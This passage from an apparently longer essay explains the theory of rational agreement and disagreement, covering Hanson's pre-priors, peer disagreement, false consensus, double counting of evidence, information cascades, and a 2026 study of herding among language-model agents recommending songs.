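*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a blog post, praises the paper but calls it "not clearly right". One difficulty is that nobody ever had a pre-prior. You could object that you have to use your actual prior to judge anything, including where priors come from. Hanson answers this kind of objection with the case of someone who is convinced that fleas sing, and then learns that experimenters altered her brain to give her odd beliefs. It seems irrational for her to keep the belief, however strongly her prior supports it. This suggests that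 the origins of a prior matter at least when they are plainly arbitrary.

How Nora and Tom should respond to each other therefore depends largely on why they disagree about the wiring. If Nora has used machines from the same laboratory, she has evidence she can share with Tom. If she is simply more trusting by nature, Hanson's argument gives her a reason to move towards Tom's view.

### Doubts about the other person's mind

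Hanson later took a more mixed position in the blog post *On Disagreement, Again*. He still thinks two people of similar ability who listen to each other should not be able to predict which of them will give the higher estimate. Finding more biases in your opponent than in yourself is weak evidence, because your opponent could probably do the same. He suggests checking whether you usually defer to people who do better than you on your own favourite tests of intelligence and knowledge. If you don't, you are probably too stubborn.

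However, he gives examples where it seems reasonable to disagree. One is a rock painted with words that make it look like a creature listening to you. In another, Hanson's wife wakes him to say that he is snoring, and he denies it while half asleep. She can be confident that he is wrong. The rock's words stay the same whatever is true, and a half-asleep man may deny snoring whether or not he did it, so neither gives the listener much evidence. A dreamer may also be sure that he is awake, but this doesn't oblige people who are awake to doubt that they are.

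Hanson concludes that if you are about as expert as other people, you can reject their consensus only when you can identify a particularly strong way the topic disrupts most people's thinking. Besides sleep, he mentions a strong desire to hold socially approved opinions, which he thinks explains many people's confidence that God intervenes in their lives. He allows more freedom to disagree to specialists who know a lot but can't easily prove it to others.

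This rule is difficult to apply to oneself. A religious believer could say that atheists are the ones who strongly want approval, in their case from other intellectuals. As a safeguard, Hanson requires specific evidence that other people's thinking has gone wrong, instead of inferring this from their disagreement. But even unjustified suspicion can prevent agreement, as Lederman's examples showed.

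### Agreeing about everyone except oneself

People can also disagree permanently about who is best at something while agreeing about how good people are overall. *Rational Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Uhlig, 2026) illustrates this with two firms deciding whether to enter a market. In one version, the better firm has an 80% chance of low production costs and the worse firm has 20%, independently of each other. Records of many similar pairs show how often both firms, one firm or neither had low costs, but do not identify the firms.

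In these records, both firms have low costs 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), exactly one does 68% of the time, and neither does 16% of the time. Only chances of 80% and 20% fit these figures, so both firms can work out that one of them is better. But the records don't show which, so each firm can go on believing that it is probably the better one. Al-Najjar and Uhlig similarly prove that, for any number of people whose outcomes are independent, anonymous totals reveal the full set of individual chances but not who has which.

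When both firms think they are probably the better one, they enter the market more readily and earn less on average. In the example, their combined profits are lower than if they agreed and were right about their chances. A researcher might therefore detect the disagreement from profits without knowing what the firms believe. The model also fits an experiment by the economists Camerer and Lovallo, in which most participants expected to profit themselves but correctly predicted that the group would lose money overall.

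Al-Najjar and Uhlig argue that no outsider can claim to know better than any particular firm. This is true within the model, but an outsider can still see that the firms are overconfident as a group. If every firm gives itself a 90% chance of being the better one in its pair, only half can be right, so their opinions are not calibrated. Hanson's argument applies here too, because each firm would need a reason to think its own confidence more trustworthy than its rival's.

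The disagreement lasts because the records are anonymous. If a firm could see its own costs over many years, it would learn whether they were low 80% or 20% of the time. So we should expect this kind of disagreement mainly where people get few results of their own. It also requires large differences in ability, since nobody can think herself special if she knows everyone's chances are about the same. Al-Najjar and Uhlig therefore expect more of it in entrepreneurship and academia than in repetitive manual work.

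### Peers who share their evidence

Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, in which two people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Kelly, in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, calls two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He argues that Aumann's theorem does not apply to disagreements between peers, because it covers only people who would agree if they had the same evidence, and these peers disagree even though they have the same evidence.

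According to conciliatory views, peers who discover that they disagree should move towards each other, perhaps by splitting the difference. The main argument is that their positions are symmetrical. Suppose each of two peers answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 questions, on average, both answer 64 correctly and both answer four incorrectly. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right on 16 of those. Someone who knew only their records would give each a 50% chance of being right when they disagree.

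Conciliation also seems to follow from deference. If you would have adopted your peer's opinion before you saw the evidence, it seems odd to ignore that opinion afterwards. Dr Ames stopped deferring to Dr Boyd because her blood test gave her evidence that he lacked, but you have no such reason to stop if your peer has seen everything you have.

Kelly replies that the symmetry may end when the two people assess the evidence. If one assesses it correctly and the other doesn't, that is a relevant difference between them, and the one who assessed it correctly may keep her opinion. She can do so without thinking that she is the better judge in general, just as a chess player can win a game without being more skilled than her opponent.

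Kelly also argues that actual disagreement matters no more than some possible disagreement. Suppose a tyrant kills everyone on one side of a philosophical debate. The survivors all agree, but the arguments are no stronger or weaker than before. Kelly concludes that we should judge the arguments themselves, and that the number of people who accept them gives us no further evidence. The example doesn't fully support this, because the tyrant creates a consensus in a way that doesn't depend on which side is right. If many careful people had judged the arguments independently and reached the same conclusion, their agreement could be evidence that someone who disagreed had made a mistake.

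Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, raise another problem for people who stand firm. If each peer infers from the disagreement that the other must have made a mistake, both seem overconfident, because each knows that she is generally no more likely to be right than the other. Kelly accepts that the peer who misjudged the evidence may reason in the same way as the peer who judged it correctly, but he thinks only the second is reasonable. However, neither can tell which of them judged it correctly without assessing the evidence again, and the one who misjudged it may repeat her mistake.

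Conciliatory views have their own problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga describes in the same book. Someone who believes that we should always move towards our peers' opinions will meet peers who reject this rule, and to follow it she must become less confident in the rule itself. Elga's solution is to conciliate about everything except how to respond to disagreement. In his chapter, Kelly defends the Total Evidence View, on which a person's justified opinion depends on all her evidence. That evidence can include the fact that a peer disagrees, but the view does not always require her to give the peer's opinion as much weight as her own.

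If Nora and Tom average 90% and 10%, they return to 50%, where they started. Averaging suits them better than it suits two advisers with independent evidence, because they have no separate evidence to combine. But it only brings their opinions into agreement, and they still need to test the machine to find out whether the sample contains lead.

### Whether the evidence permits more than one opinion

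The debate about peers depends partly on the uniqueness thesis, which is that a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude towards any claim. The thesis implies that two peers with the same evidence can't both be justified in holding different opinions. If it is false, perhaps both can keep their opinions without either having made a mistake. Feldman and Warfield think most people would reject uniqueness in practice, but suggest this may be because people with different opinions seldom have exactly the same evidence.

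Lederman states a version of the thesis in terms of probability, on which there is a single prior μ such that anyone with evidence E is fully rational about a claim only if her probability for it is μ(claim | E). He also describes a more moderate version, in which such a prior exists only for certain groups and subjects. Scientists with the same training, for example, might have to share a prior about their own field but not about politics.

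If Uniqueness is true, at least one of Nora and Tom is less than fully rational, since they have the same evidence about the wiring but give different probabilities. They could not work out from the thesis alone which of them was at fault, so they might both accept it and each believe that their own probability was the correct one.

Rejecting uniqueness doesn't clearly justify their disagreement either. If the evidence permits both 90% and 10%, Nora has to explain why she relies on one number when she admits the other is equally reasonable. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that people in different communities can justifiably accept different principles of reasoning, so Nora might say she follows her community's principles. Hanson would then ask why she thinks these are more likely to lead to the truth than the principles of Tom's community.

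## Two people who agree and are confidently wrong

Ida and Max each draw a random number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. They consider the claim that their numbers are different. Whatever number Ida holds, nine of Max's ten possible numbers differ from it, so she gives the claim a probability of 90%, and Max does the same. Each can predict what the other will say, so their opinions are common knowledge before they speak, and they learn nothing by exchanging them, however many times they do it.

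Of the 100 equally likely pairs of numbers, ten match. If Ida and Max both hold a 7, they are each 90% sure that their numbers differ, and they are wrong, although either could settle the question by saying "I have a 7". This is a false consensus, meaning agreement on an opinion that the pooled evidence would change. The other 90 pairs also produce a false consensus, because pooling would make Ida and Max certain that their numbers differ. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, give an example in which two people each flip a coin and estimate the probability that the results differ. Both always say 50%, like the agents in Liang's second four-state example.

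Like Bob and Carly's long conversation, exact cases of this kind depend on a coincidence. In a LessWrong review of the 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, two people each roll a die and estimate the chance that their rolls match. With fair dice, both say one in six and never change their estimate. The reviewer then makes the dice slightly unfair, so that the likeliest face has a 17% chance and the least likely has 16.4%. Someone who rolls the likeliest face now gives a match exactly 17%, so anyone who hears the figure knows the roll. But the players' first estimates can differ by at most 0.6 percentage points. If they treated such a small gap as agreement, they would stop there and miss the answer.

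### How often they can be wrong

Aumann's proof also limits how often such people can be wrong. If it is common knowledge that both give a claim probability q, then q is the probability of the claim given R, the smallest event that is common knowledge between them. It follows that

P(claim is false | R) = 1 − q

For Ida and Max, R contains all 100 pairs, and the claim is false for ten of them. If they had drawn numbers from 1 to 1,000, they would both have said 99.9% and been wrong one time in 1,000. Ideal agents can therefore be extremely confident and wrong, but only very rarely.

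We can use this limit to test the assumptions. Suppose two people have common knowledge that they both assign 90% to each of 1,000 unrelated claims. About 100 of the claims should be false, and chance alone would rarely raise the number above 130. If 300 are false, at least one assumption has failed. The two people may have updated badly or received false evidence, or they may share a prior that doesn't match the world. For example, a faulty machine might always give Ida and Max the same number. They would still have a common prior and common knowledge of each other's opinions, but they would say 90% and be wrong every time. Two AI models with the same blind spot could be in a similar position.

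The limit doesn't apply to people who happen to hold the same opinion without knowing it. Suppose ten of a factory's 190 machines are broken. Each of two inspectors has repaired 90 of the working machines, and no machine is on both of their lists. Each inspector is certain that the machines on her own list work. She gives every other machine a 90% chance of working, because 90 of the remaining 100 do. Both inspectors assign 90% only to the ten machines that neither repaired, and all ten are broken. Before they talk, they are wrong every time they agree at 90%. Once they hear each other's figures, both drop to 0% for those machines.

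### When agreement matches the pooled evidence

In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) used simulations and mathematical arguments to show that when people make independent, unbiased estimates, those whose answers are close together tend to be more accurate under a wide range of conditions. This result does not guarantee that people who agree have nothing left to learn from each other's evidence.

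*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) gives such a guarantee for evidence that is conditionally independent, which means that once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one person's evidence doesn't help you predict the other's. Dr Ames's blood test and Dr Boyd's scan meet this condition because the two tests err independently. Ida's and Max's numbers don't, because if you know that the claim is false, you can work out Max's number from Ida's.

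In this theorem, people agree only if their opinions would have matched each other no matter what evidence they had. When Ames and Boyd first both say 50%, they don't yet agree in this sense, because Boyd would have said 6% if the scan had been negative.

The proof uses log odds, the logarithm of the odds, because conditionally independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two people's own evidence supports log odds of Z₁ and Z₂. Their pooled evidence then supports

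Z = Z₁ + Z₂

Now suppose they have agreed on a probability B. The first person knows Z₁ and still says B, so among all the cases where they agree on B, the pooled probability averages B whatever Z₁ is. It is therefore uncorrelated with Z₁. By the same argument it is uncorrelated with Z₂, and so with their sum, Z. But the pooled probability rises whenever Z rises, so the two must be positively correlated unless neither varies. The pooled probability must therefore be the same in all these cases, and since it averages B, it is B.

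The guarantee requires people to agree on a probability, and agreeing only on a verdict may not be enough. In an example from Mossel and Tamuz, a senate of 100 people pools its evidence and announces which of two answers is more likely. Everyone else has one piece of evidence, which is right two times out of three. This is too weak to outweigh the senate's verdict, so everyone accepts it. If the senate is wrong, everyone is wrong, and adding more people outside the senate doesn't make this less likely. Evidence can also go unused in this way when people copy earlier choices.

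#### Evidence with diminishing returns

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) use a different condition. They measure the value of evidence by how much it reduces a forecast's average squared error. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth no more to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. The table gives the values for three of the examples.

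| Evidence | Value by itself | Value to someone who has the other piece |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Boyd's scan | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| Max's number | 0 | 0.090 |
| The second coin | 0 | 0.250 |

The doctors' tests are substitutes. The scan reduces the squared error by 0.042 for someone who knows neither result, but by only 0.033 for someone who already knows the blood test result. Max's number is useless by itself, but anyone who also knows Ida's can work out the answer.

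For their theorem, Frongillo and colleagues require the evidence to remain substitutes however much the two people have narrowed down each other's evidence. If this condition holds and

¼ × average of (the gap between their forecasts)² ≤ ε

then the average squared distance between either forecast and the pooled opinion is at most 10ε^(1/3). It doesn't matter how they reached agreement or how little they told each other.

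Suppose two experts, Alice and Bob, nearly agree, and the scale from 0% to 100% is divided into narrow bands. Bob can usually tell which band Alice's forecast is in, because it is usually the same as his, so telling him the band would teach him very little. The rest of Alice's evidence would be worth little to someone who knew only the band, since it could move the forecast only within that band. If Alice's and Bob's evidence are substitutes, the rest of hers is worth no more to Bob, who also has his own evidence. Learning everything Alice knows would therefore change Bob's forecast only slightly on average.

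When two forecasters agree exactly, ε is zero and the theorem implies that both hold the pooled opinion. When they agree only approximately, the guarantee is very weak. To ensure that their forecasts are typically within 10 percentage points of the pooled opinion, they would have to agree to within about 0.006 points. If they typically differ by one point, the theorem guarantees nothing.

If the evidence falls short of the condition by an amount δ, the limit on the squared distance rises by δ. Ida and Max agree exactly, but their evidence falls short by 0.09, so the limit is 0.09. Their actual squared distance from the pooled opinion also averages 0.09, since it is 0.1² in 90 of the 100 pairs and 0.9² in the other ten.

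The substitutes condition also rules out some odd conversations between rational people, such as Paula and Quentin's, in which both said 25% twice and then moved to 75% together. Under this condition, if people's opinions would match each other whatever evidence they had seen, they already hold the opinion they would reach by pooling their evidence, so further conversation can't change their minds.

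Conditionally independent pieces of evidence aren't always substitutes by this measure. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people and two independent tests are each 90% accurate. The first test reduces the average squared error by only 0.0007, because even a positive result raises the probability only to about 8%. The second reduces it by a further 0.0029, because two positive results raise the probability to 45%. The tests are therefore complements under squared error, but Mossel and Tamuz's theorem still applies to them. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends the result of Frongillo and colleagues to a strictly weaker condition.

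### Why complements hide the answer

Kong and Schoenebeck avoid this discrepancy by measuring evidence in bits. Settling a question with even odds is worth one bit, and settling one that starts at 90% is worth about 0.47. They write I(X; W) for the average number of bits that evidence X provides about an answer W. If two people's evidence, X₁ and X₂, is conditionally independent, then

I(X₁ and X₂; W) ≤ I(X₁; W) + I(X₂; W)

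They call such evidence substitutes, since the two pieces together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values.

Their bound follows from this inequality. Suppose n people have talked for a while, and each person's private evidence would now add at most ε bits to what everybody has heard. All of their private evidence together would add at most nε bits. For example, if two people could each add at most 0.01 bits, pooling everything would add at most 0.02 bits. The inequality still holds after the conversation because each message narrows down only the speaker's own evidence, which leaves the evidence conditionally independent.

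If people with substitutes state their exact probabilities, they need only one round. The others can tell from each person's odds how strongly her evidence supports the claim, and can multiply their own odds by that amount. This is why Ames and Boyd both reached 80% after a single exchange.

For complements, the inequality is reversed. Kong and Schoenebeck define complements as pieces of evidence that are independent of each other before anyone knows the answer, as Ida's and Max's numbers are. Each number alone provides zero bits of information about the answer, while the two together provide 0.47 bits. So each person may have nothing useful to add alone, even though the group's combined evidence would settle the question.

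An identity from information theory explains the difference:

I(X₁; W) − I(X₁; W | X₂) = I(X₁; X₂) − I(X₁; X₂ | W)

The left side is how much value the first person's evidence loses once we know the second person's. The right side is the overlap between the two pieces of evidence, minus any link between them that appears once we know the answer. If the evidence is conditionally independent, there is no such link, so knowing one piece can only make the other less valuable. Ida's and Max's numbers don't overlap, but they are linked once we know whether they match, so each becomes more valuable when we know the other.

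Complements can also give people a reason to keep quiet. Kong and Schoenebeck consider a prediction market that pays each trader for improving the forecast, where Alice can trade before Bob, after him, or both. On average, a trader's payment equals the number of bits of information she adds. If the question were whether Alice's and Bob's numbers matched, Alice would earn nothing by revealing hers first, but 0.47 bits by waiting until Bob had revealed his. With substitutes, she does best to reveal her evidence immediately, before Bob's makes it less valuable.

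People often can't tell how their pieces of evidence are related. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a patient who takes several tests for one disease. Two tests might detect different subtypes and so complement each other. Two others might tend to give false positives together, so a patient who treated them as independent would become too confident. The patient can't tell which is the case from each test's accuracy rate alone.

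### Counting the same evidence twice

Ida and Max made no mistakes with their numbers, so they were wrong no more often than their confidence implied. Suppose instead that they both give a claim even odds and then read the same article, which makes the claim twice as likely to be true as false. Neither has any other evidence, but each treats the other's latest opinion as new evidence and multiplies their own odds by the other's.

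| Exchanges of opinion | Odds each gives | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 1 | 66.7% |
| One | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| Three | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

The odds square with every exchange, so a fourth exchange would raise them to 65,536 to 1. The two people agree throughout, but their combined evidence is still one article, which supports a probability of 66.7%. The claim is false in a third of such cases. If they were ideal agents who agreed at 99.6%, it would be false in only about one case in 257.

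Multiplying odds works for independent evidence, but Ida and Max's opinions rest on the same article. They then multiply again, when each one's opinion already includes the other's. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives the rule for people who wrongly assume that their friends' beliefs are independent, and labels it "WRONG!"

Engineers who work on sensor networks call this error "data incest". *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) attributes it to agents who don't know how information has travelled between them. It can happen even if only one agent has any evidence. In an example from *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014), one agent tells a second what she believes, and the second reports a belief back. The first agent then counts her original evidence twice, once from her own memory and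 once through the second agent's report. Both publications propose removing the repeated information before combining opinions, but their method works only for networks with certain structures.

People's evidence often overlaps only partly. In another example from the LessWrong review, somebody flips a coin twice. The coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads.

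Their pooled evidence supports 90% if they saw the same flip and 98.8% if they saw different flips. Benjamin doesn't know which happened, so when Abigail says 90%, he should move to 94%. Multiplying their odds to get 98.8% would assume they had certainly seen different flips, while ignoring her and staying at 90% would assume they had certainly seen the same one.

People often double-count information when several reports draw on it. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiments (*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, 2019), many participants did this, so their beliefs swung too far in response to stories they had heard more than once.

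The same problem arises when software combines the opinions of AI systems. In simulations, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) varied the number of reports that came from a single original source. A method that treated the reports as independent became more overconfident as their number grew, while one that allowed for the shared source stayed close to calibrated. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) combined the confidence of two language models that had debated a question. Adding their log odds could count evidence twice, but a discount learned from data reduced the problem. If two opinions start from even odds and rest on exactly the same evidence, halving the sum of their log odds corrects for the double counting, which would bring Ida and Max's odds back down from 4:1 to 2:1.

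Too large a discount causes the opposite error. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) describes a case in which experts' pooled evidence would prove a hypothesis, but they all wrongly believe their information comes from a single source. Each thinks the others have little to add, so they reach a consensus far short of certainty.

### Agreement built on another person's mistake

People can also become confidently wrong by drawing sound conclusions from somebody else's error. In *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree*, Hellman (2012) gives an example with two traders, Anne and Bob, and nine equally likely states. A company's earnings will rise only in states 4 and 9. Anne learns which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains the state. Bob should learn which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains it, but his defective device reports {4, 5, 6} whenever it should report {1, 2, 3}. Neither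 knows about the defect. Each buys shares if they think the probability of a rise is at least 30%, and sells otherwise.

The true state is 2, so earnings will not rise. On the first day, Anne puts the probability of a rise at 1/4 and wants to sell. Bob believes the state is 4, 5 or 6, so he puts the probability at 1/3 and buys.

Anne now reasons that if the state were 1, 2 or 3, Bob would know that earnings were not going to rise, and he would have sold. She becomes certain of state 4 and offers to buy on the second day. Bob works out that she would do this only if she had started with {1, 2, 3, 4}. The only one of those states that he considers possible is 4, so he becomes certain of it too. By the third day, both want to buy as many shares as they can, and a bubble has developed.

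Without the defect, their pooled evidence would have narrowed the state down to 1, 2 or 3 and shown that earnings would not rise. Instead, both traders are certain of a rise. Across all nine states, they are certain of a rise in five and wrong in three of those five. Ideal agents are never wrong when it is common knowledge that they are both certain.

Anne was right to sell on the first day, so she would have done better to learn less. Hellman notes that in models where everything people know is true, extra information never makes a rational person worse off on average. When some evidence can be false, a careful reasoner can end up worse off by listening to someone who is mistaken.

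Hellman shows that if two people share a prior and their evidence misleads them in exactly the same states, they still can't agree to disagree. They would therefore have no disagreement to show them that something was wrong.

Hellman suggests that Anne was arguably mistaken from the start, because she never considered that Bob might be wrong. But a little doubt would not have saved her money. If she had thought that the device misreported {1, 2, 3} 10% of the time, Bob's purchase would have raised her probability of a rise from 25% to 77% instead of 100%, and she would still have bought. She would have kept selling only if she had thought that it misreported {1, 2, 3} more than 78% of the time. She needed some way to check Bob's device, since asking him why he was buying might not have helped. He would have sincerely told her that the state was 4, 5 or 6.

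## People and language models that see earlier choices before making their own

People often see what others chose without learning what evidence they had or how confident they were. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that rational people who choose one after another can all end up copying the same mistake, even if their combined private evidence would have revealed the right choice. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently showed the same thing.

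### How copying becomes rational

Suppose there are two restaurants, the Anchor and the Bell, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Every diner has a private tip that is right 70% of the time, and errors in the tips are independent. Diners arrive one at a time, see which restaurant each earlier diner chose, and pick the one they think is more likely to be better. Anyone who thinks the two are equally likely to be better tosses a coin.

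Ella arrives first and follows her tip to the Anchor. Finn arrives second and can infer her tip. If his tip also favours the Anchor, he goes there too. If it favours the Bell, the two tips cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Grace arrives third. If Finn went to the Bell, she knows that his tip conflicted with Ella's, so she has only her own tip to go on and follows it. But if Ella and Finn both went to the Anchor, she should join them whichever restaurant her own tip favours. The first two diners both choose the Anchor 59.5% of the time when it is better and 19.5% of the time when it is worse, so their choices favour it by about 3 to 1. A tip for the Bell favours the Bell by only 7 to 3, so Grace would still give the Anchor a 57% chance of being better.

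Hugo arrives fourth. He knows that Grace would have gone to the Anchor with either tip, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, as does everyone after him. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch call this an informational cascade, which begins when a person's choice no longer depends on their private evidence. From then on, people's choices don't reveal their tips. The choices support a probability of 75% for the Anchor, however many more people join the queue.

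To find how often a cascade is wrong, imagine 1,000 evenings on which the Anchor is better.

| Ella's tip | Finn's tip | Evenings | Both choose the Anchor | Both choose the Bell | They split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 490 | 490 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 210 | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| wrong | right | 210 | 0 | 105 | 105 |
| wrong | wrong | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **595** | **195** | **210** |

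When Ella and Finn split, Grace and Hugo start afresh, and the same proportions apply to them. The share of cascades that are wrong is therefore

195 / (595 + 195) = 24.7%

If p is the accuracy of each tip, the general formula is

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

Cascades also start quickly. The chance that one has not started after ten diners is 0.04%. Watching the others choose raises a late diner's chance of choosing correctly from 70% to 75%, whereas seeing all the earlier tips would make a correct choice almost certain.

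The coin causes some of these mistakes. If Finn always followed his own tip when he was undecided, Grace could work out what that tip was. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) gives a formula for this version, in which two matching choices always come from two matching tips.

| Accuracy of each tip | Wrong without watching others | Wrong cascades, coin toss | Wrong cascades, own tip |
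|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 30.8% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 15.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 5.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

A little overconfidence can therefore help a group. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of the later research, that if Finn slightly overrates his tip and everyone else knows this, the diners after him do better on average. Slightly better information can also make the group do worse. If Ella's tip were right 71% of the time, Finn would follow her even when his own tip disagreed, and so would everyone else. The whole queue would then be right 71% of the time instead of 75%. The review mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

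A cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose a newspaper as reliable as one tip recommends the Bell after a million people have gone to the Anchor. The probability that the Anchor is better falls from 75% to 57%, and the next diner whose tip favours the Bell will go there. This assumes that diners understand how little evidence the queue provides. Someone who mistook ten diners at the Anchor for ten independent tips would be 99.98% sure that the Anchor was better, and one newspaper article would not change her mind.

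Cascades also depend on limits to the evidence and the choices. Mossel and Tamuz show that if there is no limit to how strong a private signal can be, the choices eventually settle on the right answer with probability one, because someone will eventually have evidence strong enough to outweigh the earlier choices. A finer range of choices usually helps too. If each diner announced an exact probability, she would reveal her tip, and nobody's evidence would be lost. Banerjee's model is an exception, because people choose from a continuous range but only the exact right option is rewarded, so they may still copy someone's choice exactly.

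*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-study by the economist Georg Weizsäcker, which found that people in laboratory versions of the game would have got better results by copying others more often and following their own signals less. The paper also describes an experiment in which four people chose at a time. Participants did not account for how much earlier choices repeated the same evidence, and would have done much better on average by ignoring those choices.

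### Groups that keep watching each other

The diners choose once and see only the people ahead of them. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies a group whose members choose repeatedly and can change their minds. In each round, every member receives a new private signal, makes the choice that seems best at that moment, and then sees what everyone else chose.

A group whose members see only each other's choices eventually learns the right answer, but adding members hardly speeds this up. In the long run, the chance that someone working alone is wrong in round t shrinks roughly like e^(−rt), where r depends on the quality of the signals. If n people share their signals, the chance shrinks like e^(−nrt). If they see only each other's choices and the signals follow a bell curve, it can't shrink faster than e^(−4rt), however many people there are.

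Suppose a person working alone halves her chance of error every ten rounds. In ten rounds, ten people who shared their signals would cut their chance of error by a factor of about 1,000, while a million people who saw each other's choices but not each other's signals could cut theirs by a factor of at most 16.

Suppose everyone starts out making the wrong choice. New signals mostly favour the right one, but a member switches only if her private evidence outweighs everyone else's agreement. That agreement becomes more convincing with time, because if the group were wrong, she would expect somebody to have found strong evidence against it and switched by now. A larger group has more potential dissenters, but this also makes the lack of dissent more convincing, so each member needs stronger evidence before switching.

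Harel and colleagues prove that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, almost certainly every member's own signals point strongly to the right answer, so each would choose correctly if she ignored the others. In the restaurant queue, by contrast, about 30% of the diners in a wrong cascade have tips that favor the wrong restaurant.

This result is about the long run, but large groups can lose most of their evidence almost immediately. Harel and colleagues also consider groups of different sizes that receive the same total evidence in each round, so each member of a larger group gets a weaker signal. If the members pooled their signals, they would be right 84% of the time after one round and 98% after four. If they see only each other's choices, then for any given number of rounds, the members of a large enough group will almost certainly all follow the first round's majority, which is right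 about 79% of the time.

*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) shows that the limit on the speed of learning also holds in networks where people see only their neighbours' choices, and for people who plan ahead and could choose in a way that draws out information from others.

Agranov and colleagues tested a similar setting on 606 people. Participants guessed whether an urn contained mostly red or mostly green balls. Over 20 rounds, each participant saw balls that matched the majority colour 60% of the time. Those who could also see other people's guesses did better than those who saw only their own balls, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. This matches the theory, although the theorem describes the long run and the experiment lasted only 20 rounds.

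In other groups, everyone could see every ball drawn. Other people's guesses then added no evidence, but participants who saw them still guessed better than those who did not. They relied on the guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, perhaps because other people had counted more carefully. Copying can therefore help people who make mistakes with evidence, even when it would not help ideal reasoners.

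### Language models that recommend songs

In 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people listen to unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. The experiment, Music Lab, had several separate "worlds", each with its own download counts, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

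In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with 168,480 agents running on 13 language models. They used an AI music generator to create 48 new songs, so that none could have been in any model's training data. Each agent received an age, gender, country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

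Each model had 17 worlds, in which every agent ran on that model. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any recommendation counts. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

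#### How far the counts changed the choices

To measure how far a world moved from independent choice, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of the recommendations there, p, with its share in the independent world, q. They added up

p × log(p / q)

over all the songs, a quantity known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the shares are the same. If two songs would have split the recommendations evenly and one of them instead took 90%, the divergence would be 0.37.

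Seeing the counts changed the choices of all 13 models. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the Music Lab participants under weak influence, and four times as much under strong influence. Individual models varied widely. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as much.

The counts also made the outcome harder to predict. Hashemi and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference between a song's shares in two worlds with the same model and the same kind of influence. The difference was close to zero when agents chose independently. When agents could see the counts, outcomes were more than twice as unpredictable for models without a separate reasoning stage as for people. Outcomes for reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than for people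 on average, though for three of these models they were slightly more predictable than for people under strong influence.

The first few agents had a lasting effect. The table shows how closely songs' shares matched their shares in the independent world, and how closely the choices of the first 30 agents matched those of all later agents in the same world. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

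| Population | Independent choices, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Independent choices, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.349 | 0.925 | 0.149 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |

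For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the final ranking almost perfectly, while the songs' independent appeal predicted very little of it. The figures for GPT-5 are less worrying because, if all its agents have similar taste, the first 30 will choose much as the later ones do even without copying.

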